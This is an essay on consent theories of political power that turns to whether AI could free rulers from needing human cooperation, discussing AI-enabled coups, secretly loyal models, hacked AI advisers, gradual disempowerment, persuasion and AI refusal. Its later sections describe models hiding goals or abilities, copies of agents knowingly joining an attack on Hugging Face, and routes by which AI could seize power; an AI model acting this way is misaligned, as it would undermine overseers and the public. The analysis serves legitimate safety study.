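Hume thinks a ruler needs some people's support, but not everyone's. He says that the sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, against their wishes, but had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion. In *Of the Origin of Government*, he adds that a sultan could take any one person's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax. This is probably because an execution requires only a few people's help, whereas a tax requires thousands to pay.

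Hume's version of the prediction is that a ruler will fall if his soldiers desert him, and La Boétie's is that he will fall if the people he oppresses stop obeying him. Arendt's argument supports Hume's version, but oppressed people who have no influence over the soldiers can bring the ruler down by disobeying only if La Boétie's version is true.

### Sharp's six sources of power

Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a theory of how unarmed people can defeat a government. His main work, *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), runs to 902 pages and lists 198 methods, from mock funerals to mutiny. Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, presents a short version of it. He rejects the "monolithic" view, on which the people depend on their government and power flows down from the top. He thinks rulers have no power of their own, and get it from six sources that other people supply:

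| Source | What it gives a ruler | How refusal can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Subjects who accept his right to command | They stop accepting it |
| Human resources | People and organisations that help him | Officials resign or stay at home |
| Skills and knowledge | Helpers who know how to run things | Engineers and clerks work badly on purpose |
| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience and a shared faith | People break the habit or lose the faith |
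| Material resources | Property, money, transport and communications | Workers strike and taxpayers don't pay |
| Sanctions | Ways to punish the disobedient | Police look away and soldiers mutiny |

Sharp argues that rulers depend on the ruled even when they punish people for refusing to obey. Somebody has to carry out the punishment, and it produces obedience only if people fear it enough to give in. A government that shoots men for refusing to dig a ditch still does not get the ditch dug. A man whom the police have to drag to jail has not obeyed either, and no government could physically drag everyone where it wanted them to go.

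Sharp adds that the more people obey, the more easily a ruler can catch those who don't. Suppose a city's police can arrest 200 people a day. If 200 people go on strike, each can expect to be arrested that day. If 20,000 strike, each has only a 1 in 100 chance of arrest that day. Refusal becomes safer as it spreads, but the first people to refuse don't have this protection.

Sharp gives seven reasons why people obey: habit, fear of punishment, a sense of moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of self-confidence. He thinks all of these work through a person's will, and that people can change their minds. But in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) says that scattered refusals achieve little, because a united ruling minority can deal with unorganised subjects one by one. He therefore emphasises churches, trade unions, villages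 and other bodies that can act independently of the state. A society with many of these can control its rulers, but it usually loses that ability if it loses them.

Sharp thinks refusal can succeed in four ways if it spreads far enough. The rulers may come to agree with the resisters, which is rare, or decide that a compromise would harm them less than continuing the conflict. They may want to fight on but no longer be able to. Or the government may collapse.

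Sharp says refusal thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people disobey and how much the rulers depend on them. This is close to Emerson's dependence principle. It also qualifies Sharp's more sweeping claims, such as that all government rests on consent, because a group that refuses all cooperation hardly troubles a ruler who depends on it very little.

### Why obedience lasts when everyone could refuse

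Most people would rather not be the first to defy a government. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows that whether a revolt spreads can depend on who is willing to be second or third. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he will, so someone with a threshold of 0 will start a revolt alone.

Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must rebel before that person will. The person with threshold 0 begins to shout. The person with threshold 1 sees one rebel and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

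Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2. The first person shouts as before, but nobody is willing to be second, so the revolt consists of one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that the first crowd was desperate and the second content, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

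Real crowds may be less sensitive to such small differences. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that the outcome depends less on them when there is a little randomness in what individuals do. Suppose each of the 99 people who hold back in the second square has a 2 per cent chance of joining on impulse. The chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. One would be enough, because two rebels would bring in the people with threshold 2, and the rest would follow.

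The economist Timur Kuran added that people living under a repressive government usually don't know one another's thresholds, because they hide what they think, which he calls preference falsification. In an example he takes from the Czech writer Václav Havel, a greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, but he could get into trouble for not displaying it. Everyone who passes sees another sign of support for the government, which gives them more reason to keep quiet.

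Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. After communist rule collapsed in East Germany, a survey asked people there whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, and another 18 per cent said they had expected it, but not so fast. The other three-quarters or so said it had taken them completely by surprise, even though people usually exaggerate how much they foresaw.

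Granovetter and Kuran explain why people who would all prefer to be free may go on obeying without being stupid or servile, which La Boétie's account did not. But hidden thresholds also make consent theory hard to use. They explain how a government that looks secure in September can be gone by December, but nobody can tell in September which government will fall.

### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920, a naval brigade that the German government had tried to disband marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, as chancellor. The army's leaders would not order their men to fire on fellow soldiers, so the president and most of his ministers fled. The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike, and about twelve million people took part. Berlin had no trams, newspapers or electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank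 refused to give him money, and after four days he gave up.

Sharp regarded this as a classic success. Kapp had the capital and armed men to hold it, but lacked nearly everything else in the table. The case supports Sharp's view that a government needs clerks and bankers as well as guns. But the strike alone may not have defeated Kapp, since he had planned badly and most of the army was waiting to see who would win. He had also been in office for less than a week, so nobody was in the habit of obeying him, and the strikers had a legal government to return to.

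After the putsch failed, workers who had taken up arms against it in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, refused to disarm. The restored government sent in the army, which had declined to defend it against Kapp but was willing to fight the workers. The troops, some of whom had sympathised with Kapp, killed more than a thousand people.

### Campaigns since 1900

A single case can't show how often refusal works, so the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they classified about a third of these as mainly nonviolent. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had clearly helped to bring this about. They counted large concessions as partial success.

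By these rules, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think the number of participants explains much of the difference. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members, four times as many as the average violent one, since far more people are able and willing to join a strike than a guerrilla band. Soldiers may also hesitate to shoot at a large and varied crowd, because it is more likely to include their friends and relatives.

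These findings fit Sharp's theory, but the comparison has problems. People may choose nonviolent methods where the government is already weak or reluctant to kill, which would make the methods look more effective than they are. Protests that the police crush quickly may never grow large enough to count as campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for such problems, for instance by taking into account how repressive each government was, but no one can assign campaigns to countries at random.

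Another dispute is about the word "nonviolent", which in these data means that the participants were mostly unarmed. Many of the campaigns included riots. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley reported in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. If they are right, stones and petrol bombs don't always harm a campaign, contrary to what Sharp believed. This matters less for consent theory than for pacifism, because rioters have also withdrawn their obedience.

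Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In a 2020 article with data up to 2019, Chenoweth reported that their success rate had reached 65 per cent in the 1990s but fell below 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 per cent. In September 2022, the *New York Times* reported that the rate for mass protest movements might have halved again in the 2020s, to about one in six, but that figure covers only a couple of years and includes campaigns that had not finished.

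Chenoweth suggests that movements now rely too much on street demonstrations, which social media make easy to organise, and too little on strikes, which put more pressure on a government. Movements have also become smaller. At their peak, campaigns in the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the population on average, but those after 2010 involved only 1.3 per cent. Governments have also learned from one another how to divide and outlast protesters. All this is compatible with Sharp's theory, but perhaps only because the theory is so hard to test. He says that a government will lose its power if people refuse "in sufficient numbers for long enough", so whenever a campaign fails, a defender can say that the numbers were insufficient.

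To test the theory, we need to say in advance how many people are enough. Chenoweth once observed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, but later found two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. The observation is still impressive, but few campaigns have been that large, and people join more readily when a government already seems to be losing.

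### Whether frightened people consent

Sharp calls obedience out of fear "intimidated consent", and contrasts it with the free consent of people who think their rulers deserve obedience. The American peace researcher Kate McGuinness finds "intimidated consent" close to a contradiction in terms. In *Gene Sharp's theory of power* (1993), she criticizes Sharp for treating obedience as a choice in all circumstances.

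Hume would have shared some of her doubts. In *Of the Original Contract*, he grants that the first chieftains ruled with their people's voluntary and "therefore precarious" acquiescence, but he denies that governments of his own time rest on consent. He compares their subjects to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority, he argues, just because he doesn't jump into the sea.

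The critics are right that "consent" is the wrong word. Someone who hands his wallet to a robber has made a decision, but he hasn't consented. At a seminar on McGuinness's paper, the peace campaigner Michael Randle replied that Sharp's argument rests more on cooperation and compliance than on consent. If so, the prediction still seems to hold, because a ruler who wants a ditch needs people to dig it and is in trouble if they stop, whether or not they were willing.

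Rulers' dependence on the ruled doesn't make oppressed people responsible for their oppression. La Boétie calls them traitors to themselves, and Sharp says that the degree of tyranny largely reflects how determined people are to be free and how able they are to resist. But in Granovetter's second square, 99 people might all long for freedom and still stay quiet because each has chosen not to be the second person to shout, which is different from choosing tyranny.

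### Capitalism, bureaucracy and patriarchy

Sharp divides people into rulers and subjects. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that much of social life doesn't fit this division. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Under capitalism, factory workers could in principle walk out and start their own factory elsewhere, but somebody would own the new site, the police would evict them, and their old employer would replace them. No ruler needs to plan this. Sharp describes 23 kinds of strike, but he never examines capitalism as a system of power.

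Martin also doubts that independent organisations always limit power. Trade unions grew out of workers' struggles against employers, yet many later opposed strikes by their own members and helped keep women out of men's jobs. And a successful revolt may simply change who gives the orders. Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1979 largely through nonviolent mass action, but the new government inherited his bureaucracy and army and soon became repressive itself.

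Even so, Martin thinks Sharp's theory is far better than its rivals for people who want to change something. A theory of capitalism may be deeper, but it rarely helps people decide what to do next, and it can lead to what he calls "paralysis of analysis". Good organisers already know which local officials are wavering and which workers distrust one another, so they can supply much of what Sharp leaves out. Martin finds it ironic that the theory fits dictatorships best but has its largest following in liberal democracies.

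His defence is reasonable as long as the theory's simplicity does activists little harm. An organiser in a democracy who overestimates the effect of a boycott loses some time, but one who overestimates how much a dictator needs his subjects may get people shot.

McGuinness applies the theory to relations between men and women, and argues that it fails there. Her first argument draws on the political theorist Carole Pateman. Consent theory descends from the idea of a social contract between free and equal individuals, but the philosophers who developed that idea left women out and treated a wife's subjection to her husband as natural. If women never had the standing to consent, McGuinness says, they have no consent to withdraw. That doesn't seem to follow, because a wife whom the law doesn't treat as a full person can still refuse to cook, and her husband still goes without the meal. McGuinness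 notes that women have often resisted successfully, though she thinks they must have drawn on something other than withdrawn consent.

She also argues that men can control women by force, since there are nearly as many men as women and the threat of sexual violence affects how women behave at work, in the street and at home. She adds that not all men take part. Her third argument is that much of women's work is care for people who cannot look after themselves, so a mother who strikes may hurt her baby, whereas a factory worker who strikes hurts the owner.

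This last argument identifies a real drawback of refusal that Sharp neglects, but it doesn't show that refusal is impossible. On 24 October 1975, about 90 per cent of the women in Iceland stopped work for a day, including housework and childcare. Fathers had to take their children to the office, and many businesses closed. Iceland's parliament passed a law on equal pay the next year. The women could leave the children because other people looked after them and the stoppage lasted only a day.

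At the seminar, McGuinness said she would give Sharp more benefit of the doubt if she rewrote the paper. She also thought she had made male domination look too uniform and had underrated women's capacity to resist it.

### Rulers who do not need the people they oppress

Killing people who refuse to work doesn't get the work done, but a ruler doesn't always need their work. The political scientists Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer raised this objection to Sharp in 1975. As McGuinness reports it, they argued that a ruler may want land or minerals and have no use for the inhabitants, whom he can kill or drive away. They also argued that even a populous country may be unable to resist if the occupier sends enough troops, as in Norway in the Second World War, where Germany had about one soldier for every ten inhabitants.

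Norway illustrates Sharp's point as well as theirs. In 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who headed the country's government under German occupation, ordered all teachers to join a new Nazi organisation. Most refused. The authorities arrested about a thousand and sent several hundred to forced labour in the far north, but the others still wouldn't join, and Quisling dropped the plan. The Germans didn't need the teachers' help to hold Norway's coast, but they couldn't get Nazi lessons into its schools without it.

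Kosovo in the 1990s was harder for Sharp's theory to explain. Albanians made up about 90 per cent of the population, and for most of the decade they refused to cooperate with Serbian rule. They ran their own schools and clinics and boycotted elections. But Serbia had already dismissed most Albanians from public employment, so they had little work left to withdraw. Howard Clark, a peace researcher at the seminar, thought the case fitted Lipsitz and Kritzer's description. Another participant, Walter Stein, said the same of Bosnia and Rwanda, where one side wanted to remove the other and its victims could not stop expulsion or murder by refusing to work.

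Rulers can also deliberately reduce their dependence on their subjects by hiring foreigners. La Boétie noticed that bad kings hire foreign soldiers because they dare not arm their own people. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy has long recruited police from Pakistan, Yemen and other countries, while largely excluding the country's Shia majority from its security forces. When enormous crowds demanded reform in 2011, these recruits did not have to fire on their own relatives. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent further forces, and the monarchy survived. Replacing subjects with machines would also make a ruler less dependent on them.

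Sharp's defenders can reply that all these rulers still needed somebody's cooperation. The Dutch scholar Koen Koch objected that a modern state concentrates so much power that losing popular support would hardly affect it. Martin answers that Sharp counts police, soldiers and officials among the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Martin is right, but this changes what the theory offers to victims. As McGuinness points out, only the soldiers can withdraw their support from an oppressor, not the people they are shooting at. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung concluded that such victims have to win over people who have influence with the oppressor's supporters.

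In Serbia itself, such supporters later withdrew their cooperation. In autumn 2000, President Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal generated much of the country's electricity, went on strike. Crowds drove into Belgrade from across Serbia, most of the police declined to fire on them, and he resigned. Kosovo's Albanians had refused to cooperate with him for years, but he lost power only when Serbs whose work and obedience he needed refused too.

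## Whether AI removes the ruler's need for cooperation

Milošević fell because he needed miners to dig coal and policemen to hold back crowds. A ruler whose machines did both jobs would have had less to fear. Arendt saw part of this danger in 1969. She thought no government had ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. But robot soldiers would "eliminate the human factor completely", and might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pressing a button. She thought only this could end power's superiority over violence.

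She had the near future in mind, since earlier in the same essay she cites a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. The forecast was badly wrong, but her exception matters whenever the robots arrive. Her argument that violence depends on power assumes that weapons work only while the people who hold them obey. That is a fact about weapons, which engineers could change. The man with the button, like the general in his bunker, would still have no power in her sense, but the main reason to expect him to fall would be gone.

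Arendt argues that better weapons hardly help a government against revolution. This is plausible for tanks and machine guns, which make soldiers more destructive but still need soldiers to operate them, whereas robots replace the soldiers.

Even so, robot soldiers alone would not make a ruler independent of everyone else. His subjects could still hurt him by refusing to work, since killing them would not get him their labor or taxes. If he had robot workers but human soldiers, the soldiers could still desert him. Recent writers on AI worry that a ruler could have both robot soldiers and robot workers.

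### Armies and ministries loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, is a detailed modern version of the argument. It covers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots. If such systems replaced the soldiers, officials and workers that even dictators now depend on, one person might stage a coup without any human help. Strikes would then do him little harm, and he could even replace the allies who had supported him.

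AI systems might be openly loyal to a ruler. Suppose an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, who is its commander-in-chief, without specifying which comes first if the two conflict. If he then orders the robots to close parliament, they may do it.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell AI systems that work only for him to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would do the same to the generation after that. Eventually the army could buy robots that were secretly loyal to him. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but when Forethought wrote about this kind of deception, it considered it basic and easy to discover.

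A third danger is that a few people might have sole access to the best systems. In one scenario, most officers in an army consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. The plotters don't need robot soldiers, because each officer gives in when he thinks the others have, like the hundred guards who obey a dictator they all hate.

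Coup plotters don't need to control the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

One weakness in the argument is that a ruler with a robot army depends on the robots. The sultans of Egypt relied on mamelukes, slave soldiers who were supposed to be more loyal than free men, until in 1250 the mamelukes killed the sultan and took the throne. Forethought accepts that AI could do something similar. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, they might carry out a coup and then seize power from the person who ordered it. This should worry anyone planning a coup, but it wouldn't help the people he wanted to rule, because their refusal to cooperate wouldn't matter whether he or the AI held power.

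### States that no longer need their citizens

A government could also stop needing its people without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how this might happen through many small decisions that each seem sensible. They think governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps more because governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

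For over a century, about 60 per cent of national income in the United States has gone to pay for labour. A complete general strike would stop more than 60 per cent of the economy, because most machines need people to run them. If machines ran themselves and human labour produced only 5 per cent of output, the same strike would reduce output by only 5 per cent. By Emerson's reasoning, the strikers would have lost most of their power over the government, even if they were as united as before.

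A government also can't treat people too badly if it recruits its police from among them, and the police can refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken both checks and might also help governments detect unrest before it spreads. In Granovetter's first square, the police would prevent the whole revolt if they identified and arrested the one person willing to start it.

Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as a historical comparison. These governments have less need to tax their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them, and they can use the money to keep the army and other important groups loyal. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens. Every oil state also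 still employs human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed nobody.

The change might be pleasant at first. Crime could fall and public services could improve, while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws that few people understood. Citizens would still vote, but their votes would have less effect. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the worst case people could lose even their basic freedoms or the means to feed themselves. There would be no tyrant to overthrow, and they expect competition to make the process hard to stop, because a country that kept people in charge of its army or economy might fall behind one that didn't.

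### When all the enforcers decide alike

Human enforcers disagree with one another, which helps to protect everyone else. Suppose a ruler orders 100 soldiers to clear a square, and needs at least 70 of them to comply. If each soldier decides independently and complies with probability *p*, the order succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{k=70}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{100-k}$$

This adds the chance that exactly 70 soldiers comply to the chance that exactly 71 do, and so on up to 100. When *p* is 0.6, the ruler can expect about 60 to comply, but 70 or more will comply only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

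Now suppose that he uses 100 copies of one AI model instead, and that either all of them comply or none do. The order then succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

| Chance that each complies | Success with independent soldiers | Success with identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 80% |

Copies don't always help the ruler. When *p* is 0.8, independent soldiers almost always carry out the order, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the copies will all refuse. Copies help him most with orders that many soldiers would reject, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd.

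In practice, soldiers don't decide fully independently, because they watch one another and a mutiny can spread. Copies of an AI may also decide differently from one another, since they may receive different information. The difference between armies and machines is therefore smaller than in the table, but probably still large.

A ruler can also rehearse with copies of an AI model. A general who asks his officers whether they would support a coup risks arrest if one reports him. With a copy of the model on a private computer, he can try one justification after another until the copy accepts one. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give him about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the other copies in the army might then accept the same justification. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write such justifications.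 It recommends that developers keep records of how people use their systems, which would make private rehearsals riskier.

It also proposes that armies buy from several suppliers. Suppose the 100 machines run five models, with 20 copies of each, and each model independently has a 0.6 chance of complying. The ruler now needs four of the five models, and his chance of success falls from 60 to 34 per cent. That is still far above the 2.5 per cent for human soldiers. The benefit could disappear if all five suppliers had used the same AI system to design their models, because the models might then share a flaw or a hidden loyalty.

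### Paying and persuading people

A ruler may not need to replace people if AI can help him win them over. An AI system seeking power for itself could also get people to cooperate. If it had money but no robots, it could hire people to rent buildings, move equipment and sign documents without their necessarily knowing who was paying them. Neither case would refute the causal claim, since both the ruler and the system would still depend on other people. But the claim would be much less reassuring if cooperation became easy to get.

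There is good evidence that AI systems can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues, 707 in all, with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, whereas tailoring its arguments to each person made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

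In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important because people can easily tell a researcher they have changed their minds, but donating costs them money. Still, persuading someone to donate to charity is very different from persuading them to help with a coup, and people may become more suspicious of AI systems as they learn what the systems can do.

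However, small changes in people's willingness could matter a great deal. In the example of the 100 soldiers, persuasion that raised each soldier's chance of complying from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the ruler's chance of success from 2.5 to 99 per cent. The ruler would not have to convince every soldier, or convince any of them completely.

The ruler's opponents could use the same technology to persuade soldiers to refuse orders. Forethought therefore worries most about one side having much better systems than everyone else, and recommends that developers widely share abilities such as political strategy. Sharing them would help only if the opposition could reach the soldiers. A government that controlled the soldiers' phones and news might persuade them even with a worse system.

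### The people behind the machines

Forecasts about robot armies have often been wrong. *Ghost in the Machine*, an article on the history of unmanned warfare, cites a British intelligence analyst's 2017 prediction that the American armed forces would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 those forces still had about 1.28 million people on active duty, though that was their smallest active force since 1940.

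The article argues that a war for survival between well-matched countries will always eventually need large numbers of people. Its main precedent is the 1950s, when the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army and found that they were useless in minor wars. General Matthew Ridgway had concluded from the Korean War that air and naval power could not win without enough ground troops. In Ukraine, too, both sides have used enormous numbers of drones but still need soldiers. A 2023 estimate put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month, while Russia was training thousands of people to operate its own.

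This is good evidence about war between armies, but weaker evidence about whether a ruler could control unarmed citizens, which takes much less force than defeating another country. In all the historical cases, people also had to build, supply and operate the machines, so the cases don't show what would happen if other machines did that work.

Until then, the people behind the machines could refuse to help. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), the American political theorist Roger Berkowitz grants that somebody has to build, program and maintain drones, so no tyrant is completely independent. But he thinks a programmer or an electrician can justify her work far more easily than a soldier who has to arrest or kill dissenters. The programmer might fix a fault in the navigation software without learning where the drone went.

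Berkowitz also mentions the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, who had answered an uprising with extreme violence and remained in office. Berkowitz thought Assad's power was permanently diminished. Assad lasted until December 2024, when rebels advanced on Damascus and much of his army stopped fighting. His fall fits Arendt's account, but it came more than 13 years after the uprising began, and an army of drones might have kept fighting.

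### Whether an AI would still trade with people

Even an AI that nobody could control might have reasons to treat people tolerably. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that wants only to make paperclips. To make them, it needs zinc, which people own.

If a government can punish theft, the AI will buy the zinc. If no government can, but the miners can move to land controlled by a rival AI, the first AI will take only some of their zinc so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose everything will stop mining.

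Thompson works out when taxing is better for the AI. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have little reason to work, and *T* what it gets every year if it taxes them. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of zinc next year, compared with a unit now. It will tax if

$$\delta(S-s)\ge S-T$$

Suppose *S* is 100 tonnes, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40. The AI will tax if δ is at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 tonnes to it and taking everything 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it would not grow old and die.

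Thompson thinks people would have some leverage even if the AI had only one chance to rob them. They could produce just enough for themselves, leaving almost nothing to steal. To get more, the AI would have to pay them in advance. This is Sharp's remedy of refusing to work, applied in a different setting. He concludes that an AI will take everything only if it is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

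This sets a low standard for a good outcome. Thompson admits that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since an owner might feed and educate slaves so that they produce more. The argument also assumes that people's work is the best use of the resources they need. Thompson reasons that an AI could be better than people at everything and still leave the mining to them, because its time was worth more elsewhere. But people also take up land and use energy. If the AI could remove them and use robots to get 60 tonnes a year from the same land, it would do better to take everything, however patient it was.

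### Why mutual dependence may not last

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines what happens as an AI comes to need people less. Suppose an AI that controlled all resources could produce 100 units of whatever it wanted with people's help, and 90 without it. If it doesn't care about people, it will give them at most 10 per cent of the resources in return for their help, because giving more would leave it worse off than working alone.

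Now suppose people need 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can't give them this much. It makes no difference if the AI becomes ten times as productive, because it would then compare 1,000 units with 900 and still offer at most 10 per cent. If θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce alone, and *x* is the share of resources that people need, trade can protect them only if

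$$x<1-\theta$$

This assumes that *x* is also enough to keep people working. Technology may reduce *x*, for instance by letting people grow more food on less land, so people could do well even when the AI needed them very little. But once the AI didn't need them at all, trade alone would give it no reason to leave them anything.

People might also be able to threaten the AI. If they could destroy 20 of the 100 units it produced, it would have a reason to give them more. But if it became ten times as productive and they could still destroy only 20 units, they could destroy 2 per cent of its output instead of 20 per cent.

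Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good bargain. Mohseni points out that an AI with a strong bargaining position might pay people only enough to keep them working, even if it depended on them completely. It could also play one group of workers off against another. Like Emerson's builders, workers can avoid this by joining together. A small group that controlled something essential, such as the supply of computer chips, would have a lot of leverage but might use it only for its own benefit.

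Mohseni finds similar patterns in nature and history. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria, the parts that supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and cars replaced them, even though people weren't hostile to them.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than it may seem. One asks whether an AI would take everything, and the other whether people would be at least as well off as before. An AI that took 40 tonnes of zinc a year from people who had once kept it all could leave them with some zinc but still make them worse off. The remaining disagreement is about whether human work will stay valuable. Bales doubts that a sufficiently advanced system would gain much from human work. Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes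 more capable, and acknowledges that the model doesn't prove this.

An AI that neither needed people nor wanted anything they had might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this but replies that an AI with unlimited goals could always use more land and energy. Thompson's argument seems more convincing while AI systems still rely on human workers, and Mohseni's seems more convincing for a hypothetical system that runs its own factories. Both arguments rest on simple models, so they show what follows from certain assumptions, not how likely any outcome is.

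If AI systems' dependence on people is temporary, people should use their leverage while they have it. An AI that promises to share resources later may have no reason to keep its promise once nobody can punish it. People could refuse to let AI systems become more independent until they had better guarantees. But Mohseni notes that if people will stop any system that seems too capable, a capable system has a reason to hide its abilities.

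### AI systems that refuse

A robot soldier removes the check on its commander only if it obeys him. Anthropic makes this point in the constitution it published in 2026, which describes how it wants its AI system, Claude, to behave. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks.

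Forethought had proposed similar rules, under which developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to hide loyalties in other systems. An AI's refusal could in one way be a stronger check than human conscience. If a ruler had replaced his whole army with copies of one model and the model refused to take part in a coup, he would have no soldiers for it. But if he found a way around that refusal, every copy might take part.

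The attack on Hugging Face is a reason for doubt, because the agents joined it even though they recognised it as unethical. They weren't soldiers ordered to overthrow a government, but the case shows that many copies of an AI system can knowingly do the same wrong thing at once.

A general who wants to overcome a soldier's conscience has to threaten or persuade him, but whoever controls a model can retrain it. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including retraining, because its values might turn out to be bad. It also asks Claude to stop helping if someone has stolen it or taken control of it illegitimately. But Claude could do so only if it noticed what had happened and its new controllers hadn't already trained the instruction away. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, not every specialised one.

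Even a system that reliably refused illegal orders would have to decide which orders were illegal. Suppose a president and a supreme court each accuse the other of breaking the constitution. Forethought warns that if the robots follow the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people may have too much power. If the robots defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they rely on their own judgement, they would be deciding who governs the country, and they may accept a clever loophole that no human soldier would take seriously.

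Forethought also suggests ways to keep people necessary. If each junior officer could command only a few robots, a general who wanted to use thousands would have to persuade hundreds of officers. More tentatively, it suggests that a country could forbid its autonomous weapons to fire on its own citizens and leave any human uprising to human soldiers. These rules would deliberately preserve the dependence on other people that earlier rulers could not avoid. But they might make an army slower, and a government that feared defeat by a faster enemy would be tempted to drop them.

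## Institutional power from collective acceptance

An army rule might let an officer command ten robots but not eleven. Nobody could discover this limit by examining the officer or the robots, because it exists only in a rule that other people accept. John Searle thought all political power depended on this kind of acceptance. He explains why in *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, a 2002 talk that he published in another version as *Social Ontology and Political Power* (2003). He had lived through the student revolts at Berkeley, and the political philosophy he had learned did little to help him understand them. He thought philosophers, who asked what a just society would be like, should first ask what a society is and what sort of power a president has.

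### From a piece of paper to money

Searle begins with collective intentionality, which exists when two or more agents share a belief, desire or intention and know that they share it. Animals have it when they hunt together. People can also act together to give objects functions, as when several of them use a log as a bench. The log can serve as a bench because of its shape and strength.

A ten-dollar bill is different, because nothing about its paper and ink enables people to buy lunch with it. It has a status function, which a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Searle writes the rule behind a status function as "X counts as Y in context C". For the bill, X is a piece of paper that the American authorities have printed, Y is money, and C is the United States. He calls such rules constitutive because they make a new activity possible.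 There would be no checkmate without the rules of chess, whereas people could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use.

The status carries deontic powers, which are rights, duties, permissions or authority. The bill's owner may use it to pay a debt, and other people have a duty not to take it. Searle says that recognising a deontic power gives people a reason to act that doesn't depend on what they want. A woman who sees a stranger's bill on a café table has a reason to leave it there, even if she would like the money and nobody is looking.

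Whether the bill is money depends on people's attitudes, but not on any one person's, so someone who decides that it is worthless is wrong. Money doesn't have to be a physical object. In a later article, *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle notes that most money exists only as records in banks' computers, so there is no physical X for the status to attach to.

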